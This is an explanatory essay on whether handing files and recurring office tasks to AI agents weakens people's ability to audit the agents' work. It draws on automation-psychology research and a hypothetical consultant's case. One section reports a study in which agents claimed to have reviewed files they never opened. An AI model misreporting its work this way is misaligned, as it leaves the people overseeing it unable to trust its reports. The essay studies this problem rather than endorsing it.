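# Does handing files and workflows to AI agents weaken people's ability to check them?

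## What an agent's user must know to catch its mistakes

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by itself. Given access to a folder and a one-sentence instruction, it can identify, rename and sort the files, merge duplicates and delete what looks like junk. It can also take over an office routine, such as entering each month's invoices in a ledger. The person who gave the instruction is responsible for the result but does little of the work. To audit the work, which means checking it closely enough to find its errors, that person has to compare the result with something, and often all they have is their own knowledge of the files. If people get that knowledge by handling their files, then giving the files to an agent may take away what they need to check its work.

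### What Claude Cowork does with files and routines

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026. According to the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the user gives the agent access to a folder, and the agent can then read, edit or create files in it. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, lists uses such as renaming, sorting and deduplicating local files, drafting documents from source files, summarizing research, and extracting data from contracts and records. Users can also save a job for the agent to repeat, and Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* suggests sorting a folder periodically. The agent starts these jobs at the set time without waiting for the user, but a job that needs files stored on the user's computer runs only on that computer, and only while it is awake.

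Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop*, a worked example for new users, advises them to grant the agent access to the desktop and "walk away". The agent sorts more than 180 scattered items into five folders, and its summary lists the number in each, including 53 photos, 24 documents and 75 code project folders. The agent also removes three empty files and four empty folders, and moves some backup folders in with the documents. The user couldn't tell from these counts whether one of the 24 documents belonged somewhere else.

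A permission prompt is a request for the user to allow one action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes a manual mode, in which the agent asks before it acts, and an automatic mode, in which a safety check by the AI itself replaces most prompts. In late 2026 Anthropic was making the automatic mode the default on most plans. The agent still asks before it permanently deletes a file, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that this protection does not apply when the agent clicks and types in other programs on the user's screen. The same page tells users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command". It advises them to watch for unexpected patterns, keep backups, and accept responsibility for whatever the agent does on their behalf.

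Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sampled 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organizations between 11 and 31 May 2026 and used an automated classifier to sort them into 20 categories of work. Business process and operations was the largest category, with 33.4% of sessions, and includes tasks such as reconciling spreadsheets and pulling scattered updates into one report. Content creation and copywriting made up 16.4%, software development 8.7%, running software infrastructure 7%, research 6.4%, data analysis 5.8%, document processing and extraction 4.1%, sales operations 4% and personal assistance 3.8%.

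None of the categories Anthropic names is specific to file organization. A session spent tidying a folder could fall under business operations, document processing or personal assistance, so the figures don't show how common such sessions are. They are better evidence that people hand over office routines. Even for those routines, the figures are shares of a sample rather than total numbers of sessions, because Anthropic capped the number of sessions it collected each hour. Also, no human read the sessions to check the classifier's labels.

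### Knowing the files and knowing the agent

Researchers who study how people use computers speak of a user's "mental model". *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a person's internal representation of a system (here, the machine), built up through use and shaped by what the person already knew and expected. In its example of a faulty model, a user believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on an exclusion list, and so unintentionally sends sensitive data to an outside company.

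A mental model of one's data is what a person knows, without looking, about which files exist, where they are, which version counts and how they relate. It is separate from knowledge of the agent, and a person can have either without the other. An engineer may know that agents tend to misread scanned pages but not know which of two scanned contracts is in force. The owner of the contracts may know that at once, yet wrongly believe that the agent cannot overwrite anything. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025) reports from earlier research that knowledge of the agent helps a person decide where to look for errors and how far to rely on it. That knowledge does not give them the right answer for a particular file.

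### A consultant's 2,000 files

Suppose a consultant asks an agent to tidy 2,000 files from six years of work. The number is realistic, since the blog post *I tried using Claude Cowork to organize 2,200 files* describes a larger job in a single downloads folder. The agent does most of the work well but makes four errors.

- It deletes the interview notes from a finished project, having taken them for scrap.
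- While converting an old fee spreadsheet to a newer format, it changes one of the figures.
- It finds two versions of a report, keeps the wrong one in the client's folder and moves the other to a folder for old versions.
- It files a contract under the wrong client. The contract names only a holding company, which the consultant knows to be the owner of a different client.

At the beginning of every month, the consultant also starts a saved task. The agent collects her subcontractors' invoices, renames them, enters the amounts in a ledger and charges each amount to a client. One subcontractor has always worked on client A's project. In March she moves to client B's, but her invoices don't mention the change, so the agent keeps charging her time to client A every month.

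Several of these are silent errors, meaning mistakes that produce no warning, failed test or visible gap. How easily the consultant can detect them depends on what she can compare the result with. Suppose she has a full backup from before the tidying and a log of every action.

| Error | What the backup and the log show | What someone must still know |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted notes | A file is missing | Whether the notes still mattered |
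| Changed figure | The contents differ from the backup | Nothing, if the agent had no reason to change figures; otherwise, which figure is right |
| Wrong version kept | Two different reports, one of them now among the old versions | Which version the client accepted |
| Contract under the wrong client | The same contract, unchanged, in a new folder | Whose contract it is |
| Invoice charged to the wrong client | Every invoice present, and a ledger total that matches the payments | Which project the subcontractor is on now |

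The changed figure is the easiest error for a program to catch. The program can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, before and after the agent's work, and the hash must stay the same for any file the agent should only have moved. For the converted spreadsheet, the program would have to compare the figures themselves. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured corruption on a similar principle. In the study, 19 models made 20 successive edits to real documents, in pairs that should cancel out. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back. Any difference from the original at the end was an error. The three best models of spring 2026 corrupted a quarter of the content on average. Newer models have since replaced them, so the rate is out of date, but the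 kind of damage is instructive because the errors were few, severe and unannounced. The method worked because the researchers knew in advance what the final document should be. When a user has asked for real changes, a comparison shows the wanted and unwanted changes together, and somebody has to tell them apart.

Hashes are less useful for checking duplicates and versions. One example in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that grade agents' work, uses an instruction to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a separate folder. Hashing identified seven pairs with certainty, but it could not settle whether the instruction meant both files in each pair or only the spare copy. The AI grader accepted a reading that the benchmark's checking script rejected. The consultant's two reports are harder still, because they differ and the later one may not be the version the client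 accepted. People have trouble with this even in folders they made themselves. In *Folders as Workplaces and the Impact on Relationships Between Files*, a qualitative study of two groups at an academic institution, participants had the most difficulty with files derived from other files when they came back to find and identify them.

Agents made mistakes like the misfiled contract in *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which had them sort scattered records into folders and compared the results with the source's original arrangement. In one set of tasks, the agents had to reassemble software design proposals from excerpts and file each proposal under the group that owned it, which the excerpts never named. They put 96% of the proposals back together. Yet in 596 of the 1,250 outputs that the researchers analysed level by level, every proposal was intact but at least one was under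 the wrong owner. All 596 would pass a check that every record is still present and unchanged. The best agent scored 83.2 out of 100 across all the tasks, so such mistakes are not confined to weak models, though the score measures agreement with the source's arrangement, and some of the departures might have served a reader just as well. The researchers could count the misfiled proposals because they had the original arrangement. The consultant has nothing to compare the agent's work with unless she remembers the right arrangement or can work it out again from the documents.

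To catch even the errors that a log can reveal, the user needs a log that the agent did not write. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents running on twelve models by asking them to review sets of files, then comparing each final report with the recorded actions. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 80.4% either claimed full coverage or did not mention the unopened files. The misreporting rate could be higher or lower when agents tidy files instead of reviewing them. Still, a consultant who checks an agent's work against the agent's own summary may miss an error because the summary is also wrong.

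### Not looking, not knowing and lost skill

The consultant may miss the misfiled contract because she reads the summary, finds it plausible and moves on without opening the folder. This can happen even if she remembers whose contract it is.

Or she opens client A's folder, sees the contract there, and misses the mistake because she no longer remembers which client the holding company belongs to. More time for checking would not help her much, because she doesn't know what should be in the folder and the contract would still seem to belong there.

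The fee spreadsheet is a clearer example of lost skill. The consultant opens it and remembers the project, but she has not priced a job herself for two years, and she fails to notice that the fee is far too low for the work. She lacks the general ability to judge a fee, so she could miss the same error in a stranger's files.

All three result in an approved error, so a high approval rate alone cannot show which of them is at work. Users' impressions do not show this either. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of complaints about agents' conduct from Reddit, then asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of failure. The kinds they rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice, but the study did not test whether anyone noticed them.

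### The claim in four links

The main worry about delegation is that people won't know enough about their files to catch an agent's errors. This worry rests on four assumptions, any of which could be false: organizing files builds knowledge of them, delegating that work removes the knowledge, catching an agent's errors requires it, and nothing else can replace it.

There is some direct but thin evidence that organizing files helps people understand them. Jones, Phuwanartnurak and colleagues (2005), in *Don't Take My Folders Away!*, interviewed 14 people about the folders they kept for a project and asked whether they would give them up for an ideal search tool. Thirteen refused. Some said that folders let them see how things were related, and one said that creating folders helped her understand her information better. That last point is one person's remark, and the researchers did not measure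 what anyone remembered. People also learn about their files by writing, sending and searching for them, so sorting them may add little.

Delegation could reduce what the consultant knows in two ways. She may never learn where new files go, and what she already knew may become false because the agent has moved the files. But people who don't know what files they have can't lose that knowledge by delegating. *I tried using Claude Cowork to organize 2,200 files* describes someone who had put off the sorting for years and had no idea, before the agent's inventory, of owning 805 PNG images and 290 PDFs. For a neglected folder, the realistic alternative to an agent is that nobody sorts it, and the owner may know more after delegating than before.

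Only some errors require such knowledge to catch, as the table shows. A program with a backup can find altered files for an owner who remembers nothing about them. Catching a wrong version, a misfiled contract or a mischarged invoice does require that knowledge, and the claim depends mostly on errors like these.

The last step in the argument is its strongest claim as it stands. Much of what the consultant has forgotten is still in the contract, in old emails or in a colleague's memory. The agent also keeps a record, and Anthropic suggests asking the agent where a lost budget spreadsheet ended up. That may be enough for finding a file. It is less useful for an audit, because an agent that has misfiled a contract can correctly report which folder it is in and still be wrong about which client it belongs to. The emails would show who signed, after some searching, but the consultant will search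 them only if something about the contract has already made her doubt that it is in the right place.

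## Why delegation might weaken checking, and why it might not

When engineers automated industrial plants and cockpits, they kept a human operator to handle whatever the automatic controls couldn't. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that this arrangement leaves the operator with the hardest part of the job and takes away the practice needed to do it. The worry that handing files to AI agents weakens people's ability to check them is a version of her argument.

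### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill, which gets worse without use. An operator who has only watched a plant for months may overshoot when he has to control it by hand, and then he can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from his own correction. He also needs to know how the plant behaves. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and Bainbridge held that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

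The operator must also know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. According to Bainbridge, they kept in mind the results of their own predictions and decisions more than a set of readings. A consultant who enters her own invoices has similar knowledge. She probably knows that a subcontractor has moved to client B's project, since she arranged the move, and entering the March invoice by hand makes her use that knowledge. If an agent enters it, she still knows about the move, but nothing prompts her to think of it.

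Bainbridge thought watching for faults was nearly as hard as taking over. She cited research showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a source on which very little happens. The watcher must also know what correct behaviour would look like. Bainbridge called the job "an impossible task" when a company has installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator can't check those decisions one by one and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

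Some of this doesn't apply to files. Moving a contract doesn't take fine motor control, and few filing errors have to be fixed within seconds. A misfiled contract stays where it is, so the consultant can spend an hour checking it. Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". Her points about knowledge apply better. One is a problem with helping the operator by displaying target values, since a computer that can work out the right values could do the monitoring itself. Likewise, if a program could determine who owns the holding company named in the consultant's contract, the agent could have used it to file the contract correctly. The errors left for the consultant to find will tend to be the ones that depend on something only she knows.

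### How an owner might stop knowing and stop looking

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies pilots, uses the term "situation awareness" for perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A person who supervises an automated process without taking part is "out of the loop" and so knows less about its current state. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley attributes the resulting poor performance to lost skill and lost situation awareness. She traces the loss of awareness to complacency, changes in feedback, and passive instead of active processing of information. She and Kiris had found evidence for the last of these in an earlier experiment.

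Endsley's main example is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo, marked R on their map, and entered R into the flight computer. In its database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew were busy with other tasks and took more than a minute to notice. They then spent several minutes working out what had happened while the aircraft kept descending. Endsley attributes the first delay to trust and poor monitoring, and the second to being out of the loop. Filing a contract in the wrong client's folder is a similar error, since the folder, like the beacon, is a valid choice.

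Passive processing is the easiest of these ideas to apply to files. People who sort files by hand have to decide where each one goes, but to approve a finished sort they need only see nothing wrong. Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they didn't have to think about it, and the same doubt applies to an agent's neat summary of folders and counts. People may also remember less of what they expect a computer to store for them.

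The best evidence that active work helps memory comes from word lists. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave 24 students 100 cards each. Some students saw a word and the first letter of a related word, such as "rapid" and "f", and had to produce "fast" themselves. The others read the complete pair aloud. The students who produced the words later recognized more of them and were more confident about it, and four further experiments gave the same general result. In two of these, the researchers told only some students that a test was coming. The warning made no difference, which matters here because people rarely sort files in order to memorize them. In another experiment, students went through the same list five times, and by the last two rounds memory for the words they read was catching up with memory for the words they produced. Similarly, an owner who keeps opening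 files that an agent sorted might come to remember them as well as if they had sorted the files themselves.

Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007) pooled 86 studies in *The generation effect* and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. In *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, Schindler and Richter (2023) found a similar benefit, 0.41, for people who generated the content of a text instead of reading it, and extra time on the task didn't explain it. Texts are at least closer to a consultant's documents than lists of synonyms are.

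The largest of these reviews, by McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, covered 126 articles. On average, people remembered 58% of what they had generated and 48% of what they had read. Several of its finer results bear on files:

- Memory for the item itself improved by about 12 percentage points, but memory for its context by only 3. Within context, details such as source and location improved by 8 points, while visual details such as font colour got worse.
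- The benefit was about 12 points for lists of up to 25 items and 6 points for lists of more than 50.
- Meaningless strings of letters showed no benefit at all.
- People remembered more when the task left them freer to choose what to produce.

A folder of 2,000 files is far longer than any of these lists, so the benefit of sorting it by hand could be small. It might be larger for an owner who invents her own folders and file names than for one who follows a fixed scheme, and it might not extend to names like "scan_0047". The comparison is also imperfect because an owner who moves a contract into a folder generates only a decision about it, not the contract itself. Slamecka and Graf found no benefit for recognition of the cue words printed next to the generated ones. By analogy, an owner might remember the folder name she made up better than the documents she put there. But word-list experiments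 could also understate what an agent's user loses, because the people in the reading groups read every word and she may never see most of the files.

Delegation also changes the feedback a person gets. While sorting by hand, the consultant may notice that a folder already holds a file with the same name, or that a contract looks out of place beside the others. Bainbridge reported that manual operators often learn enough within a few seconds of acting to correct their own errors. If an agent does the sorting, the agent gets this feedback instead of her. But feedback on filing is often slow even for people who do it themselves, since a misplaced contract may cause no trouble until somebody needs it two years later.

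All of these mechanisms concern what an owner knows, but an owner who knows everything can still be complacent. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, usually after it has worked well. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. On this account, the consultant skips the contracts folder because she has a proposal to finish.

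Users of AI describe something similar. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users about times when they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully. One had examined the system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others deliberately skipped checks when little was at stake, which may be sensible. Another participant started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, but errors that go unnoticed can't prompt people to do that. These few people's recollections help to explain how checking might decline, but not how often it does.

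### Why checking might hold up, or even improve

Many people check work that others did. A manager approves expense claims for trips she didn't take, and a financial auditor examines accounts that someone else kept. They can compare the work with receipts, bank statements or a budget, and an auditor can also ask a supplier to confirm a balance. The consultant could likewise compare each month's invoices with a list of current projects. This seems to deserve more weight than it gets in Bainbridge's argument. But many managers and auditors learned to judge the work by doing it earlier in their careers, so her worry about the next generation remains. A small business may also lack a second record. If the client accepted a version of the report over the phone, the only evidence may be the consultant's memory.

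People who do the work themselves can also miss its errors. Suppose the consultant wrongly believes that the holding company belongs to client A. She will file the contract under A, and when she looks at the folder later, she will approve it for the same reason. If an agent files the contract there because of a similar address, an owner who knows the right client can catch the mistake. Delegation then adds a second view of the files. This advantage shrinks if the agent learns where things go from the consultant's existing folders, because it may copy her mistakes along with her system.

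Delegation also frees time that people could use for checking. At 30 seconds a file, sorting 2,000 files by hand takes almost 17 hours. If an agent does it instead, the consultant could spend two hours checking 240 of them at the same pace and still save almost 15 hours. But people don't necessarily use freed attention to supervise the machine. Bainbridge described a study in which pilots reported planning in more depth with the autopilot on during aircraft emergencies, apparently because they didn't also have to fly the plane. They reported planning in less depth in abnormal environmental conditions, which the autopilot was presumably handling for them. One user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. If the consultant fills the hours she saves with other clients' projects, those projects will compete with checking for her attention,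 the condition under which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency.

Many people, like the blogger with 2,200 files, knew their files poorly to begin with and have little knowledge to lose. Even an owner who knows her files well can't lose much in the first tidying, because she has already learned about them from six years of handling them. Any loss would build up over later months, as new files arrive and she handles none of them. Recurring jobs like the invoices should therefore weaken her knowledge more than a single clear-out of a half-forgotten archive.

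Finally, a more accurate agent makes fewer errors for people to catch. Bainbridge warned that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to intervene. The speaker in a presentation hosted by NASA described a similar trade-off, in which a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. Neither point shows that people would be better off with a less accurate system, since that depends on how much rarer failures become with greater accuracy and how many more of them get past the person checking.

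### A formula for missed errors

A simple formula puts the two sides on one scale. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

missed errors = N × e × (1 − a × k)

Here N is the number of files, e is the agent's error rate, a is the chance that the owner looks at a given error, and k is the chance that she then recognizes it. She catches an error only if she both looks at it and recognizes it, so the chance of catching it is a × k. Complacency lowers a. Forgetting what should be in a folder lowers k, and so does losing the skill to judge a fee. For 2,000 files:

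| Situation | e | a | k | Errors made | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner knows her files well | 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 20 | 14.6 |
| Owner knows less | 1% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 20 | 16.4 |
| Owner knows her files well but looks less | 1% | 0.05 | 0.9 | 20 | 19.1 |
| Owner knows less, but the agent is more accurate | 0.2% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 | 3.3 |

The well-informed owner still misses 14.6 errors, including 14 she never looks at. Her knowledge helps only with the other six, so if she lost a third of it, she would miss just 1.8 more. With the same loss, she would miss six more if she looked at everything, and 0.3 more if she looked at only one error in 20. Losing knowledge therefore matters most for careful checkers and hardly at all for someone who approves nearly everything unseen.

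Small changes elsewhere can make up for the loss. If k stays at 0.6, the owner can get back to 14.6 missed errors by raising a from 0.3 to 0.45. Cutting the agent's errors from 20 to about 18 would have the same effect without any more checking.

The owner can also raise a without opening more files. Suppose she opens 100 of the 2,000. If she picks them at random, a is 0.05. If she chooses the contracts and the old reports, and half of the agent's errors are there, a is 0.5, and she misses only 14 errors even with k at 0.6. To choose well, she has to know enough about the agent and her files to guess where the errors are.

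The formula treats a and k as independent, but they probably aren't. In Endsley's account, a person's mental model guides what they notice as well as how they interpret it. A consultant may stop at the holding company's name in client A's folder if she remembers the company, but scroll past if she has forgotten it. Forgetting can also make an agent look better than it is. In a random sample of files, the owner finds errors at a rate of e × k, so when k falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the error rate she sees falls from 0.9% to 0.6% even though the agent hasn't changed. That seems like a good reason to check less. If a drops to 0.05 as a result, she misses 19.4 of the 20 errors.

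Greater accuracy may also change which errors remain. Better agents might first stop making the mistakes that anyone could spot, and continue making those that depend on private knowledge. If k were only 0.2 for the four errors in the last row of the table, the owner would miss about 3.8 of them instead of 3.3. That is still far fewer than 14.6, but the formula gives every error the same weight, and a single misfiled contract can harm the consultant more than a dozen misplaced screenshots.

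## Experiments with automated control systems

Psychologists were comparing people who run a process with people who only watch it before Bainbridge published her argument. Their experiments and later ones used cursors, simulated aircraft and nuclear control rooms rather than files. But these experiments can separate whether a person looked at the work from whether they had learned enough by doing it to recognize a mistake. In an office, the two usually occur together.

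### People who steered and people who watched

The nearest classic test of the claim is *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1979), in which five people steered a cursor on some trials and watched an autopilot steer it on others. They noticed faults faster when steering and were only slightly less accurate. Because the same people did both jobs, anything they learned by steering could also have helped them when they watched.

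Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, therefore used separate groups. A cursor had to follow a target moving around a screen. At unpredictable moments the computer changed how the cursor responded to the controls, which made the cursor harder to keep on target. Participants had to press a trigger when they noticed the change. If they didn't press it within six seconds, the change counted as missed and the system began returning to normal. About five of these changes occurred in each trial of two and a half minutes. Participants were paid more for detecting the changes well, so everyone had a reason to keep looking.

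The experiment lasted six days, and the groups changed jobs halfway through:

- One group steered for three days and then watched for three.
- Another watched first and then steered.
- A control group watched for all six days.

In the first half, the people who steered were clearly faster and more accurate than the people who watched. In the second half, which is more relevant to delegation, people who had steered and were now watching detected faults better than people who had never steered. Extra time in the laboratory doesn't explain this, because the control group did no better in its second half than first-time watchers. People who had watched first had only a small advantage when they began to steer, and it was gone by the second day.

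The researchers had thought that the feel of the controls explained much of the advantage of steering. But it can't explain why people who had steered earlier were better at watching, since they were no longer moving the cursor by hand. They must have kept some knowledge of how the cursor behaved. In the formula for missed errors, their *k* was higher, while the pay and the simple task kept *a* high for everyone.

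This finding supports the claim that doing a job helps a person check it later. A consultant who kept her own ledger for years before giving it to an agent is like the group that steered first. An assistant who joins her later and has only reviewed the agent's entries is more like the control group. The finding suggests that the assistant will miss more errors than the consultant.

However, the experiment is limited as evidence about handing files to AI agents. The people who switched from steering to watching did so from one day to the next, so the results don't show whether their advantage would have lasted a year. The sample was also small. *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), the journal version, reports 18 people, or about a dozen in each comparison of two groups.

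The kind of knowledge also matters. Three days of steering teach a general pattern because the cursor moves by the same rules throughout. Some of the consultant's ledger also follows patterns, so after enough months she knows roughly what each subcontractor charges. But the name of the client behind a holding company is a single fact, and she wouldn't learn it by filing other contracts by hand.

### When doing the work gets in the way

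Not every experiment found that controlling a system by hand helped people detect its failures. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft without being able to see outside. Depending on the trial, they steered the whole aircraft, only its sideways movement, only its up-and-down movement, or nothing. The autopilot controlled the rest. The pilots missed failures only in a direction they were steering themselves.

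Gawron reports a possible reconciliation from another researcher, Rouse. Rouse suggests that controlling a process helps a person notice failures only if the work itself provides clues and leaves enough attention to use them. Steering a cursor is simple, but landing an aircraft blind takes nearly all of a pilot's attention. By this reasoning, sorting 2,000 files by hand could be a poor way to catch mistakes in them, because deciding where each file goes leaves little attention for checking the previous one. Entering six invoices a month should leave much more.

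Automation seems more likely to weaken people's checking when they have several jobs, as the consultant does. Gawron describes an experiment in which people steered, managed fuel and dealt with engine faults. They detected 70% of the faults when they handled the engine task manually, but fewer than 40% when they monitored an automatic system that did it. Complacency could account for much of this difference, so it may reflect how closely people watched the engine more than how well they understood it.

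The review also includes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier, who gave 30 maritime students one of two systems for diagnosing faults on a ship. With one, students had to enter values from the affected subsystems before they got any advice. The other did the whole diagnosis automatically. Both systems gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic one took more wrong actions. After the researchers removed both systems, the students who had entered values themselves solved problems in a more structured way. This task is closer to office work than steering is, because the activity that helped was gathering and entering information.

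### Taking over after a failure

Many later experiments measured how well people take over when automation stops. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. They varied how much control each person kept. After the expert system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from active to passive processing.

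That result fits the worry about delegation well, but a later experiment by Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, complicates it. Kaber and Endsley describe the set-up in more detail in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. The researchers defined ten levels of automation by dividing four functions between person and computer: monitoring the screen, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation stopped three times and the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked the student what was happening.

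Students recovered better from a failure if they had been carrying out the task themselves, one box at a time, than if they had been lining up boxes for the computer to process, even when they had made all the decisions. Kaber and Endsley suggested that the students who lined up boxes were thinking about future boxes rather than the current state of the screen. Similarly, when the consultant writes filing rules for an agent to apply, she makes the decisions but may not know what happened to each file.

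Students' answers to questions about the screen showed that they understood the task's priorities and progress better at four levels where the computer chose the option or shared in the choice, including full automation, than when they worked manually. The researchers thought that a lighter workload had left students more time to take things in. Automation could therefore slow a person's recovery when it carried out the task, but improve their understanding when it took over choices. For files, understanding matters more than quick recovery, so this experiment is less worrying for delegation than its results on recovery suggest. It also provides little evidence about any particular level, since its 60 recovery trials were spread over ten levels, an average of six each.

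Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize a 2014 meta-analysis and defend its conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA stands for "degree of automation", which depends on how many stages of a job a machine does, from gathering information to carrying out a decision, and how completely it does each. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that a higher degree of automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder.

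The meta-analysis covered 18 studies. For each one, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result. They then scored how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 (complete disagreement) to +1 (complete agreement).

| Outcome | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 |
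| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |

These averages support a trade-off, but they don't show its size. The researchers ranked two conditions differently only if the difference was statistically significant, so a small decline and a large one could receive the same score.

The harm appeared greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. An agent crosses this boundary when it deletes likely duplicates instead of listing them for the consultant to deal with. In studies where automation crossed it, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The exact figure deserves little weight, though, because only two of the six studies in that comparison seem to have measured performance after a breakdown.

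### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most of the people in these experiments were students doing unfamiliar tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis recruited anyone else. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation. Only one, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it also found no effect.

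Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) also presents evidence from simulated nuclear plants. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped when something failed. In the records, the researchers found 17 moments when operators had probably fallen out of the loop. Experts examined these cases, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. In another experiment, participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures, and the level of automation didn't affect their awareness or how they handled failures. However, most of those participants were engineers, and they worked alone and didn't have to use the automated system.

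The strongest challenge to the view that more automation weakens human oversight came from an experiment with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested a computerized system that helped the crews carry out procedures. Contrary to prediction, the crews' awareness increased with the degree of automation, and they handled failures about equally well at every degree. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the results of simple experiments to complex work.

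Wickens and colleagues replied with several objections, two of which matter for files. One is that the fault was in the plant, where a valve didn't close, while the procedure system kept working throughout. Automation that helps people manage faults might well improve their handling of one. Testing this is like testing whether an agent can help the consultant find a contract that she misfiled herself, which is little evidence of whether she would notice that the agent had misfiled it.

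The other objection is that Jamieson and Skraaning measured the crews' general understanding, whereas an audit of files often depends on particular facts. They tested awareness by asking operators how important different readings were in a given situation. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Likewise, the consultant can know that it matters which report the client accepted without knowing which one it was.

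Wickens and colleagues also noted that the study had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to reveal a difference in how they handled failures. The operators' own ratings supported the trade-off, since they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation. Given these objections, the study doesn't seem to refute the lumberjack effect. But evidence that the effect occurs among professionals is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open.

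The dispute matters because a file owner is partly like a student and partly like a nuclear operator. Unlike an operator, she has no licence, written checking procedure or colleagues in the room. But she knows her own material far better than a student knows a screen of moving boxes after a short practice, so the professional studies give some reason to expect less harm than the student experiments suggest, at least while her knowledge is fresh.

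It may also be hard to keep someone informed just by showing them what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that such displays helped when the automation controlled individual components, but didn't find the same benefit when it took over the steps of a procedure. An agent that tidies a folder is more like the second kind, so its owner may not learn much from a running display of its actions.

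### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

An experiment lasting a few days can't show how years of automation affect a skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots who had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different automatic systems switched off.

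The pilots' physical flying skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they sometimes practised without the autopilot and the system that tells them how to steer. Yet when they flew the arrival that way, they left their assigned course on only one of 48 occasions, and their results were not significantly worse than with full automation.

The pilots had much more trouble with navigation. All had learned to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, but none still practised it. They still remembered how to tune the equipment and reach the beacon, but made errors later, when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots didn't set the final course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Casner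 described the missing skill to Inside Science as keeping a picture of the flight in one's head: "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

This is the closest parallel in aviation to a mental model of one's data. The consultant also needs to keep track of which subcontractor is on which project and which version of a report counts.

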